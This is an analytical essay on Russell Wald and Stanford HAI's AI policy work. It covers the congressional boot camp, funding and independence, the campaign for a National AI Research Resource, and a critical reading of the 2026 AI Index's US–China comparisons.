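# Russell Wald and Stanford HAI's approach to AI policy

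## Who is Russell Wald, and how does Stanford HAI work with Congress?

Russell Wald is the executive director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which conducts research and also advises and teaches policymakers. His background is in politics and government relations, not computer science, and he joined HAI in 2020 as its first director of policy.

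HAI opened in March 2019. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who helped create the ImageNet image database, founded it with former Stanford provost John Etchemendy and computer scientists Chris Manning and James Landay. In May 2026, Stanford merged HAI with its data science programme and kept the HAI name (Stanford HAI, *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute*, 2026). Landay now directs the combined institute. Li advises Stanford's president on AI and co-chairs HAI's advisory council with John Hennessy, a former Stanford president.

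On its *About* page, Stanford HAI explains "human-centered" to mean that human impact should guide AI, that AI should augment people rather than replace them, and that its design should draw on human intelligence. Landay more specifically asks developers to bring in social scientists, doctors or lawyers, and the affected communities at the start of a project. A legislator couldn't decide how to vote on a bill from these principles alone. Seven years after its founding, Stanford HAI described Landay as still working to define what "human-centered" means in practice.

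HAI's policy work often concerns compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, need so much compute that companies build them rather than universities. This is why Wald has campaigned for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing power and data.

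### From Hoover to HAI

Wald worked in national security before he worked on AI. The earliest job listed in Stanford Law School's biography of him was at the Los Angeles World Affairs Council. At Stanford he was special assistant to Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence agencies, and to Ashton Carter, who served as defense secretary under Barack Obama. He also managed national security programmes at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre on the Stanford campus. From 2016 to 2020 he led Hoover's government relations, covering national security, cyber and technology policy.

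In 2014, he, Zegart and Herb Lin founded Stanford's first boot camp for congressional staff, which became the model for his later work. A Stanford HAI course booklet credits the three of them. The subject then was cybersecurity, and expectations were modest. Wald told VentureBeat in 2023 that someone on the Intelligence Committee had said that moving staff from a three to a five on a ten-point scale of knowledge would be a service to the nation.

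Wald was HAI's director of policy and then its managing director for policy and society before becoming deputy director in 2023. Event biographies, including Singapore FinTech Festival's *Russell Wald* and Milken Institute's *Russell Wald*, give 2020 to 2022 as the dates of the first two roles, but that end date is too early, since VentureBeat still called him managing director a week before the August 2023 boot camp. Stanford HAI (2023) announced his promotion to deputy director on 7 November 2023, though he may have started a little sooner, because he signed with that title on a travel form dated 15 August that Stanford University (2023) filed with the House of Representatives. He had become executive director by January 2025, when he gave the seminar covered in The Stanford Daily's *HAI executive director calls for reform in academia* (2025).

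### Papers, replies and briefings

HAI scholars present their work to government in several forms. White papers are long and usually argue for a particular idea. In one from May 2022, Wald and seven co-authors proposed an AI research institute that like-minded countries would share. Issue briefs are shorter, such as the one Wald and eight colleagues published in July 2026 on world models, AI systems that represent an environment and predict how it will change in response to actions.

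HAI's scholars also answer many of the requests for information that federal agencies publish to invite comment before settling a policy. Russell Wald's profile page on the Stanford HAI website includes two replies from 2025 that he co-signed, one on the White House's AI Action Plan and one asking the government to fund larger academic research teams. Faculty also testify at hearings and brief officials in private. There is little public record of the private briefings, though some meetings are documented, such as the one Li and the political theorist Rob Reich had with President Biden in 2023.

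HAI states that its papers express their authors' views, so the world models brief gives the position of its nine authors, not of the institute. HAI's own publicity makes this easy to miss. *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (Stanford HAI, 2026), an interview with three of the authors, introduces the brief as "from" the institute.

Some of the papers are written for a single group of lawmakers. In March 2024 Wald and nine co-authors published *Exploring the Impact of AI on Black Americans* for the Congressional Black Caucus, the organisation of Black members of Congress. According to Stanford HAI's summary, the paper identifies where AI could deepen racial inequalities and where it could benefit Black communities, and relates both to the caucus's policy initiatives. Wald's co-authors included Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist who has served as president of the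 group Black in AI, and Michele Elam, a Stanford professor of English. The subtitle uses the word "considerations", which is softer than "recommendations". HAI already knew the caucus's executive director, who had attended the 2022 boot camp.

### The congressional boot camp

The Congressional Boot Camp on AI is a three-day course on the Stanford campus for the aides who advise members of Congress and draft their bills. The staffers come from both parties and both chambers, and they generally have to apply. Wald told VentureBeat that he wants people from many offices, not only from the committees that already specialise in technology, because AI will affect health care and labour as much as science policy. He refuses to hold the course in Washington, where a sick child or a busy day would pull people away.

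Stanford covers the travel. The 2023 form it filed lists about $516 for a return economy flight, $118 for ground transport, $735 for three hotel nights and $249 for meals, or roughly $1,600 for one staffer.

LegiStorm, which tracks congressional staff, used travel disclosures to count 24 participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, or 83 in all, split almost evenly between the parties. A Stanford HAI overview from November 2025 gives the total as "more than 80", which fits those three years and probably leaves out the August 2025 class. The booklet for the latest course, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has biographies of another 24 staffers. Eleven worked for Democratic members, eight for Republican members, two for Republican policy groups and three for committees. Even without the 2025 class, the total has passed 100.

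Wald wants participants to learn what AI can and cannot do and how it affects society. They do no programming, since he considers it counterproductive to have policy staff build a model. In August 2026, the first day covered data, chips, safety and governance, with a dinner talk on jobs by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The second day covered health care, robotics, schools, government uses of AI and the role of business. On the last day, the group visited a national laboratory and then heard about scientific research, energy, national security, law and AI agents.

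The hour on safety covered systems such as driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft, as well as biased inputs and models whose decisions are hard to explain. No session title on the agenda referred to catastrophic risk from frontier models. At least one participant would probably have welcomed a session on it. Daniel Park, policy counsel to Senator Josh Hawley, listed AI alignment and control as a special interest in his biography.

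Other universities compete with Stanford to teach Congress about AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) describes a Johns Hopkins University session for about 50 congressional staffers in Washington and similar sessions by Princeton.

### Does teaching Congress change what it does?

Wald says the boot camp is meant to give staff the tools for critical thinking, not to tell them what to do. That is a reasonable aim for a university, but it makes success hard to measure, because a well-taught staffer could support or oppose any bill.

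The public evidence is mostly headcounts and anecdotes. Wald told VentureBeat that a Ways and Means Committee aide who attended an AI boot camp in 2019 (HAI dates its programme from 2022) later became US Trade Representative. This shows that congressional staff sometimes rise to important jobs, but not whether a few days at Stanford affected her decisions in that role.

The course's influence is also hard to judge because staffers who attend may already be working on AI policy. When Will Burns attended in August 2026, he was already working for Representative Jay Obernolte on a national framework for AI, including whether federal law should override state rules, so his attendance doesn't show whether the course shaped that framework. A fairer test would compare the offices of staffers who got a place with the offices of those who applied and did not. HAI presumably has the applicants' names,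 since applications rose 40% in 2023 alone, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

However, Wald told Politico in April 2026 that he had warned Congress about large language models before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that Congress ignored him. He sees the same thing happening with world models, which he says many lawmakers could not define. The Decoder's *Researchers warn US politics is repeating its ChatGPT mistake with world models* repeats the account but does not say whom he warned, when, or what he asked them to do. The claim rests on his memory, but it is plausible. In 2021 HAI had launched a research centre on foundation models, the broad class that includes language models, and the centre's director, Percy Liang, spoke at the boot camp in August 2022. Two dozen congressional aides therefore had access to one of the field's leading experts three months before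 ChatGPT. If Congress still ignored the subject, either the aides did not take in the message or they could not get their bosses to act. Both explanations would cast some doubt on the theory behind the boot camp.

The recent record is no more encouraging. House Speaker Mike Johnson's office sent someone to the 2024 course, according to LegiStorm. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson joined AI executives at the White House in September 2026 and promised "steady hands" but no legislation. It would be unfair to blame the course for that, since a Speaker can understand AI and still not want to regulate it.

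HAI can point to a clearer response to one piece of research. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, worked with a team studying how the tax authorities choose whom to audit. Ron Wyden, as chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, publicly praised researchers for finding racial bias in the algorithms behind those choices, and HAI quotes him in its overview. He was reacting to a specific finding about one agency, which is easier to act on than a general education in AI.

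### Money and independence

HAI has taken money from Nvidia and Google, which both have a large stake in federal AI policy. Since 2022 it has also run a corporate affiliate programme, with the consulting firm Accenture as founding member. Hennessy, the advisory council's co-chair, chairs the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He said in Stanford University's *Why Stanford is restructuring for AI’s next era* (2026) that part of the council's job is to help find and secure the resources HAI needs.

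In May 2024, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, published the most detailed criticism to name HAI's people, *Ro Khanna’s AI Academic Roundtable Stacked with Big Tech-Connected Scholars*. Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, had invited 22 academics to Capitol Hill as an objective alternative to corporate voices. The group found that 15 of them, including Li, Brynjolfsson and Reich, had ties to large technology companies through jobs, consulting, research money or the funding of their institutions, and that Khanna had disclosed none of these ties. It described HAI as backed by Google and Microsoft, and noted that Brynjolfsson's Digital Economy Lab had received support from Google. Some of the ties it counted are weak, such as having helped run a conference that technology companies sponsor. The group acknowledged that many of the scholars were respected and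 that some had criticised the industry. It objected to the lack of disclosure, but gave no example of a funder changing a result.

HAI's reply dates from its first year. In Stanford HAI's *On Independence and Influence* (2019), Etchemendy wrote that the institute was seeking money from federal grants, foundations, individuals, corporate gifts and corporate research grants to avoid depending on any one source. He added that "no outside entities set our research agenda or determine its outcome or dissemination." He also defended contact with companies on principle, arguing that they will do most to determine AI's effects on people, so their view deserves a hearing alongside their critics'. Reich gave Tech Transparency Project a similar answer in 2024, citing a policy that bars donations which might compromise HAI's independence. HAI's researchers also created the Foundation Model Transparency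 Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose. This is some evidence for HAI's position, since an institute captured by industry would be unlikely to choose such a project.

I find a different objection harder to answer. David Evan Harris, a scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in CITRIS's *Is Silicon Valley pricing academics out of AI research?* that companies can influence which research areas get attention without censoring anything.

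HAI says donors do not control its research agenda or results, but scholars who know which projects attract money can favor those projects without a donor telling them to.

The 2023 boot camp got most of its funding from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity, and Wald said that his division took no corporate money, according to Best of AI, a site that summarises other outlets' reporting. At the time, he ran only the policy division. As executive director, he now oversees both the industry programmes and the policy work, so keeping the two separate no longer separates him from corporate funders.

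Companies also take part in the boot camp. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke at the main dinner in August 2026 with Li and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and Wald moderated. Most of the speakers are academics, though, and the boot camp differs a good deal from the trip described in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026). On that trip, a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin at the industry's expense to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

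Li's case is the most direct conflict of interest. She is co-founder and chief executive of World Labs, which builds world models, and she co-wrote the July 2026 brief on how to govern them. In HAI's interview about the brief, she warned that a few rich firms could shut out startups and universities. Wald agreed and called for publicly funded pools of robot data. Those ideas may be sound, but a startup in the field could gain from them. The interview introduces Li as HAI's founding director and does not mention World Labs, although the boot camp booklet from the same month does.

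<!-- Two corrections to the text above: "I would not be fair to blame the course" should read "It would not be fair to blame the course"; "I find a different objection harder to answer" should read "A different objection is harder to answer". -->

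## Why does Wald want public computing for AI research, and what has come of it?

Wald wants the federal government to give university researchers the computing power and data they cannot afford, so that companies do not do all the leading AI research. He made this case in *We Must Pass the Create AI Act* (Stanford HAI, 2023), an essay supporting the bill that would establish the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in law. He had argued for it at greater length two years earlier in a white paper he co-wrote, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021).

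### The argument

The argument for public computing begins with cost. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepMind spent more than $25 million training AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, one of the country's leading academic centres, had a total budget of $90 million in 2019. Companies also have a lot of customer data. Federal agencies hold valuable data on climate, health and employment, but outside researchers struggle to access much of it.

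Researchers then move to where the resources are. In 2011, new AI PhDs were about as likely to go into industry as academia. Ten years later, two-thirds went into industry and less than a quarter into academia. The Stanford Daily reported that Wald gave similar figures, about 70% and 20%, at his January 2025 seminar.

When companies employ most AI researchers, they also choose most of the research questions. Wald wrote in 2023 that companies care only about profit and that academic labs, which think further ahead, are "being completely shut out." He cited the AI Index, which counted 32 breakthroughs from industry in 2022 and three from academia. He argued that public money would pay for research that nobody expects to be profitable soon, as it did for GPS and the internet.

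The evidence on cost and careers is good, but it is harder to show that companies neglect important questions. Counts of who made breakthroughs don't show which questions went unstudied. Ho and colleagues offer better evidence, a study which found that private AI research covers a narrower range of topics than academic research. Their example of protein folding is less convincing. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a group led by University of Washington scientists built an open-source competitor without a NAIRR, and DeepMind made AlphaFold widely available anyway.

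Computing power alone would not bring many researchers back either, because companies pay far more than universities. Wald seems to recognise that money for machines is not enough, since he told the students at the seminar that academia must reform to stay in the "AI game", although the newspaper did not report which reforms he wanted. The reply he co-signed that year addresses the staffing problem more directly by asking the government to fund larger academic teams.

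A modest NAIRR might do the most good by supporting independent tests of AI systems, since testing a model generally takes much less computing than training one. Ho and colleagues expected academics to use it to audit large models for bias and privacy violations. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said in *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) that he hopes it will also support research on preventing a loss of control over advanced AI. But testing also requires access to the model, which a NAIRR could not force a company to grant.

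### The 2021 blueprint

Ho, King, Wald and Christopher Wan developed their plan with students in a Stanford Law School course. They called the resource a National Research Cloud and wanted to open it to "principal investigators", the faculty members whom universities authorise to lead research projects. Investigators in any field that applies AI would qualify, and students would get access through the faculty they worked with.

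Every investigator would receive a basic allowance of computing time, and those who needed more would apply for it. This would spare most researchers a grant application. Canada's national computing service already worked similarly. In 2021, 80 volunteer reviewers helped it process 651 applications for larger allowances in five months.

The authors left businesses out, partly because the United States has more than 31 million small ones and partly because they thought basic research was in more trouble than commercial AI. In July 2022, Stanford HAI (2022) warned the federal task force planning the resource that admitting businesses at the start could delay it. But a year later, Wald supported a bill that he said would serve startups as well as academics. The current House and Senate bills would both admit small businesses that have received federal funding.

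The plan for government data was more cautious. Researchers would start with data that agencies had already made public, then apply separately for each project that needed more sensitive data. Agencies that released valuable new datasets would get computing time for their own staff in return. Researchers could get satellite images early, but they would get tax and veterans' records only after stronger controls were in place.

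The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies share personal records without consent. To avoid breaching it, Ho and colleagues advised against making the resource a federal agency and wanted agencies to release only data that did not identify individuals. They proposed starting with research centres attached to existing agencies and later moving to a public-private partnership.

They also had to decide how closely to oversee the research. Reviewing every project in advance would be unworkable, and it could give the government too much influence over what academics study. The resource would therefore investigate projects with basic access only after someone alleged a serious ethical violation. Researchers who wanted restricted data or extra computing would have to submit an ethics impact statement first.

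### Rent or build?

The blueprint's main spending decision was whether to rent computing from commercial cloud companies or build public machines. Ho and colleagues compared the cost of Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with the cost of renting equivalent hardware from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for five years. Both had 27,648 of the same graphics processors, the type of chip that matters most for training AI.

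They put Summit's cost at about $192 million. This included up to $155 million for construction, $15 million for one-off engineering and about $15 million for maintenance, plus interest. For AWS they used public prices, less a 10% discount that a major university had negotiated.

If the processors ran constantly, AWS would cost about $1.44 billion, 7.5 times as much as Summit. If researchers used them heavily for 8.4 hours a day, five days a week, AWS would cost about $540 million, 2.8 times as much. Negotiation was unlikely to close the larger gap, because AWS would have to cut its pre-discount price for constant use, about $1.6 billion, by 88% to match Summit's $192 million.

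The comparison probably understates Summit's cost. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it may omit some running costs, and they report that Oak Ridge's computing facility requested $225 million in 2021 to operate all its systems. Much of that money was for other machines, but if Summit accounted for a third of it each year, that would add $375 million over five years and bring Summit's total to about $567 million, slightly more than AWS would charge under fluctuating demand.

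Building therefore makes sense only if researchers keep the machine busy. They probably would, judging by Canada's service, which had more demand than it could meet. The service also found that commercial cloud would cost four to ten times as much as running its own machines.

Because a new public machine would take about two years to build, Ho and colleagues recommended that the government first pay for time on commercial clouds, which researchers already knew how to use, and test a public machine in the meantime.

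### Would it strengthen the cloud companies?

In October 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research groups that study technology's effects on society, urged the task force not to pursue shared computing at all. They argued that the government would have to license it from the large technology companies for years to come. They said a programme meant to reduce those companies' power would instead give them more money, make researchers more dependent on their tools and make the companies harder to regulate.

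AI Now and Data & Society also noted that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired a national security commission that recommended the idea and included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. VentureBeat (2020) reported that AWS and Google supported the 2020 bill to set up the task force. John Etchemendy, then co-director of HAI, had told the magazine *Science* that building a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake" because it would soon be obsolete. The two groups wanted to spend the money on scholarships and on research into AI's social effects, much of which needs little computing power.

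Ho and colleagues partly conceded this, writing that their plan would not "categorically prevent or shift the centralization of power within the tech industry." But they replied that a public machine would also need hardware from a concentrated industry, and that the government could not build one quickly.

The reply about hardware leaves much of the objection unanswered. A government that buys a machine can choose its software and does not have to keep renting from the seller. Renting creates the kind of continuing dependence that worried AI Now and Data & Society. The blueprint's own figures also support their case, because renting could give the cloud companies several times as much public money for the same computing.

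However, the two groups went too far in claiming that there was no plausible alternative to the companies' platforms. A national laboratory was already running the Summit supercomputer, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had long paid for others at universities. Etchemendy's remark also does not show that HAI had settled on renting, because the blueprint, which he reviewed, treated public machines as a much more serious option than he had.

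Both sides gave too little weight to the amount of money involved. The task force eventually proposed $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. Five of the largest technology companies spent $80 billion on research and development in 2018, so a year of the plan would cost about half of 1% of that. This is too little to make those companies much more powerful or to do much to restore the balance between industry and academia.

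### From the first call to the 2026 bills

Li and Etchemendy called for a national resource in 2019. In March 2020, HAI published an open letter signed by the leaders of 22 universities, and in January 2021 Congress created the task force, which included Li, as part of a defence bill. The task force's $2.6 billion plan, which HAI summarised on its page *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)* (Stanford HAI), also covered ethical review and privacy protections.

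Congress did not pass the CREATE AI Act to put the resource into law, so the NAIRR began as a pilot. President Biden ordered the pilot in October 2023, and the NSF launched it in January 2024. The House Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act in September 2024, as Axios (2024) reported, and a Senate committee approved its own version.

In *Can the CREATE AI Act Pass the Finish Line?* (Stanford HAI, 2024), Wald called the bill "low-hanging fruit" and said he was optimistic, but that it would have to be attached to legislation that Congress had to pass before the end of the session. It was not, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

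Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, reintroduced it in the House in March 2025. Two senators from each party introduced a Senate version on 29 April 2026, and the House Science Committee approved an amended version of Obernolte's bill 29 to 0 on 25 June. LegiScan's *US HB2385* still listed that vote as the latest action in early September. The unanimous vote is encouraging, but the committee also approved the bill in 2024, and it did not become law.

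Obernolte is also trying to include the NAIRR in a much broader AI bill, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). His draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would override many state AI laws and add rules on frontier model safety. A larger bill might give the NAIRR a better chance of reaching a vote. But the NAIRR could lose the support of members who like public computing and want states to keep their own AI laws.

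The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would require the NSF to establish the NAIRR within a year. The House version, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), would require this only if the NSF's director judged the pilot successful. Neither version authorises a specific sum, although on the day the House committee approved its version, it also approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the federal AI standards center.

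### What the NAIRR has now

In September 2026, the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) lists the operations center's main jobs as coordinating the organisations that supply computing and data, running a national website where researchers can find them, and providing training and support.

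The award works out at $7 million a year and the task force's plan averaged about $433 million, roughly 62 times as much, but the two sums cover different things. The award pays people to run the service, while federal agencies, universities and companies separately supply the machines that researchers will use. A fair comparison would include the value of that computing time, which neither the NSF nor the San Diego center gives in its announcement.

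Even for an operating budget, $7 million is small. Canada's service planned to spend C$20 million (about US$15 million at the time) on support, training and outreach in 2018, though Canada has about a ninth of the US population.

The pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, according to the NSF. Bruch counts about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. Many of them presumably got computing time they could not otherwise have afforded, but the totals do not show how much time each received or whether the research was useful. The pilot is still far from the 2021 plan to give every eligible investigator a basic allowance.

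AI Now's prediction about the companies was partly right. The pilot depends on more than 25 private partners, including large technology companies. Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, was still sceptical of the pilot in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). But the operations center belongs to two public universities with their own supercomputers, so the companies do not control the whole system.

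### How much credit does HAI deserve?

HAI has a good claim to the original idea. It has variously said that Li and Etchemendy "conceived" it and that they were among the first to call for it, but VentureBeat also credited them with the first proposal in 2020.

Wald's clearest personal contribution was to the law that created the task force. According to the blueprint's disclosures, he built a coalition of universities, civil society groups and companies and lobbied Congress to pass it. This is good evidence of his role because the disclosures were meant to declare an interest, not to advertise an achievement. But others, including Schmidt's commission and the cloud companies, were pushing for the same law, so it is impossible to say whether it would have passed without him.

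HAI deserves less credit for what came later. Biden ordered the pilot, the NSF built it, and government agencies and private partners supplied the computing. The committee vote in June doesn't show that HAI's teaching worked either, because Obernolte's aide Will Burns didn't attend HAI's boot camp until August, more than a year after Obernolte introduced the bill.

### Extending the idea

Wald has helped apply the same reasoning beyond the NAIRR. The HAI brief *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* also addresses the gap between universities and companies, and argues for a larger academic role in AI that serves the public. He has also called for publicly funded robot data, out of a similar concern about who can afford to do research.

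The 2022 white paper extended the idea to a shared international institute. Like American universities, many countries cannot afford leading AI research alone. Congress has yet to settle funding for the NAIRR, which is purely American, and an international institute would be harder to set up because its members would have to agree on who pays, which countries may join and whose privacy laws apply to the data.

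## What does the AI Index measure, and what does Wald conclude from it?

Wald used a count of breakthroughs from the AI Index, HAI's annual collection of data on AI, to argue that companies were shutting academics out of AI research. The Index grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence and has tracked the field since 2017. The ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, came out in April 2026.

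### Who produces it

Sha Sajadieh of Stanford leads the staff and edits the report. Wald is on the 18-member steering committee that oversees it. He is also credited as a contributor to the chapters on policy and public opinion, but not to those on AI models and their performance.

Five committee members are affiliated with companies, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google. Stanford HAI presents the Index as neutral measurement in a field where companies with a stake in the results produce much of the data, yet the report ranks Anthropic's and Google's models. There is no sign that either man influenced the ranking, which comes from public votes on another organisation's website, but a committee can affect which measures get the most attention.

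Most of the AI Index's data come from outside sources. The research group Epoch AI supplies the list of notable models, and other data come from providers including LinkedIn, GitHub and the consulting firm McKinsey. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, come from public leaderboards and from the companies that make the models. The Index's staff mostly organise these figures and do calculations with them, such as converting test scores into percentages of human performance.

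Epoch's researchers list only models that advance the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations. They also keep adding older models, so counts from different editions don't match exactly. The Index credits a model to every country where one of its authors works, so its country totals for 2025 add up to 107 although the list has 102 models.

### Models, money and laws

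Industry produced 93 of those 102 models and academia produced two. Five were industry-academia collaborations, and two came from elsewhere. In the 2022 figures that Wald cited, industry led academia 32 to three, so the imbalance he complained about has become much worse.

University researchers have nearly disappeared from the list of notable models, but other findings in the same edition make Wald's claim that academic labs are "completely shut out" look too strong. Most large AI models built for science come from collaborations between sectors, and some of the best are small. One genomics model with 200 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, outperformed another nearly 200 times its size. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the additional graduates went into academia.

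Lynch (2026) reports in *Inside the AI Index* that companies worldwide invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, up 130% from 2024. Private investment, a narrower category, was $344.7 billion. The United States accounted for $285.9 billion of that private investment, about 23 times China's $12.4 billion.

That ratio leaves out most of what the Chinese government spends. Lynch notes that state investment funds put an estimated $912 billion into Chinese industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 4 Economy* (2026) lists a new $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies, eleven times China's private AI investment for the year. A chart on the report's web page, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), shows 85 publicly backed AI supercomputers in China and 41 in North America. This comparison is more relevant to Wald's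 campaign for public computing than private investment is, although a count of machines doesn't show how powerful they are.

HAI's November 2026 update, *The Jagged Edge of the AI Boom*, puts AI investment above $1 trillion. Such totals depend on the period they cover and on whether they include acquisitions, data centres and spending that companies have only announced, so this figure doesn't necessarily mean that investment nearly doubled after April.

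The main finding on legislation is that governments are moving in different directions. In 2025, the first bans under the European Union's AI Act took effect; Japan, South Korea and Italy passed national AI laws; and the United States moved towards deregulation. More than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 8 Policy and Governance* (2026). This shows that interest in AI policy has spread, but it doesn't show that regulation has spread, because a strategy can be little more than a statement of ambition.

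### How far behind is China?

The finding that attracted the most attention was that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". This finding is based on Arena scores, as Rogelberg (2026) explained in Fortune. Arena is a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, so a model gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

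In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had a rating of 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

The percentage means little because the zero point of a chess-style rating is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave the predicted votes unchanged but shrink the gap to 1.6%. Converting the 39 points into votes is more useful. Under the standard chess formula, people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, which is a small but real lead.

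The United States' lead also grew between February 2025 and March 2026, whichever of the AI Index's two figures for February 2025 is used. The 2025 edition reported that the lead fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. The 2026 edition puts the February 2025 lead at only 0.4%, with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 five points behind OpenAI's o1. The figures may differ because the 2026 edition uses a version of the ratings that adjusts for the style of an answer.

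The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) made the change look more dramatic by comparing the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023. Those older gaps match the 2025 edition's figures for tests of general knowledge and programming. They measure how many more questions the American models got right, so they can't be compared with the 2.7%, which is a difference in Arena ratings.

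Stanford HAI is also inconsistent about whether China ever took the lead. The report says the two countries' models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and in different places it says DeepSeek trailed, matched and surpassed the best American models in February 2025. But the description of the Arena chart on Stanford HAI's web page says American models "lead throughout".

### What Wald said on Fox News

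Wald discussed the findings on *Fox & Friends* on 13 April 2026, according to George Mason University, where he is a visiting fellow. According to the summary published with Fox News' *AI report shows China closing gap with US*, he said China was rapidly closing the gap, largely because of its open-source community.

This was a fair description of the period from 2023 to early 2025, but not of the year before he spoke, when the gap widened from five points to 39. His explanation is also only partly right. DeepSeek-R1, which brought China closest to catching the United States, was an open-weight model, which anyone could download. But by March 2026 the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed, was closed, and it was rated ten points above the best open-weight model, GLM-5, which had 1,454. Open-weight models had also fallen further behind closed ones, from seven points in August 2024 to 49.

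Openness could still have helped indirectly, because Chinese developers can study and build on one another's published models. The Arena ratings can't show whether that happened.

### Scores and months

The gap between two models can be measured as the difference in their scores today or as the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current level. The second measure also depends on how fast the leader has been improving, so the two can give very different impressions.

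In the AI Index, the top American rating rose by 98 points between February 2025 and March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, American companies would have reached China's March 2026 rating about five months earlier. So a 2.7% gap, which sounds like a tie, can also be described as a useful head start of five months.

Later estimates in months cover open-weight models in general, but the best of these are Chinese. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. These results support Wald's emphasis on China's open-source community better than the Arena ratings do.

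Epoch AI found a longer delay in cybersecurity, in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026). Casual users on Arena rarely test these skills, and a model can be nearly as pleasant to talk to as its rival but much worse at breaking into a network.

The better measure depends on the decision. A business choosing a chatbot can reasonably treat a 56% preference as a near tie and buy the cheaper one. A government worried about cyberattacks needs to know the delay in months, because that is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same abilities. Telling Congress only that the gap has "effectively closed" could lead it to undervalue that time.

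### Can the measurements be trusted?

The most serious published criticism concerns Arena itself. Singh and colleagues argued in 2025 that companies could test different versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They also found that some companies had more access to Arena's data than others, and that training on such data improved scores on tests derived from Arena. A high rating may therefore partly show that a company has learned what Arena's voters like. Meta disputed a similar complaint that year about specialised versions of its Llama 4 model.

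Stanford HAI describes these problems and acknowledges in its report that independent testers sometimes get lower scores than developers announce. But it still bases its main claim about China on Arena, and says it "assumes that company-reported results are accurate." The report would be more convincing if it marked which scores outsiders had confirmed.

The report also seems to have misread one of its sources. It says that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. The figure comes from Truong and colleagues, who used statistics to flag suspicious questions for experts to check. The accompanying chart labels the numbers "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be faulty. The text gives the method's best precision as 84%, which is 42 out of 50. The 42 is therefore probably a number of questions,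 not a percentage, and GSM8K's test has more than a thousand questions. If so, the report greatly exaggerates how bad the test is.

Smaller discrepancies are more understandable in a report this long. The share of people in the United Arab Emirates who use generative AI is 64% in the report and 54% in Lynch's summary. Closed models' lead over open ones is 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, apparently because the two calculations divide by different models' ratings. These discrepancies don't change the broad findings, but anyone quoting a figure to Congress should check it first.

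### Trust in government

Wald also told Fox News that only 31% of Americans trusted AI regulation, compared with 84% of people in China, and that this created challenges for American adoption and policy. The survey measured people's trust in their own government to regulate AI. The United States had the lowest result of any country surveyed, and Singapore had the highest, at 91%.

Distrust may slow adoption. The United States ranks only 24th in the use of generative AI, at 28.3%, while Singapore reaches 61%. However, two countries don't establish a pattern, and Stanford HAI finds that adoption is strongly related to national income. The Chinese figure is also uncertain, because people there may be reluctant to tell a pollster that they distrust the government.

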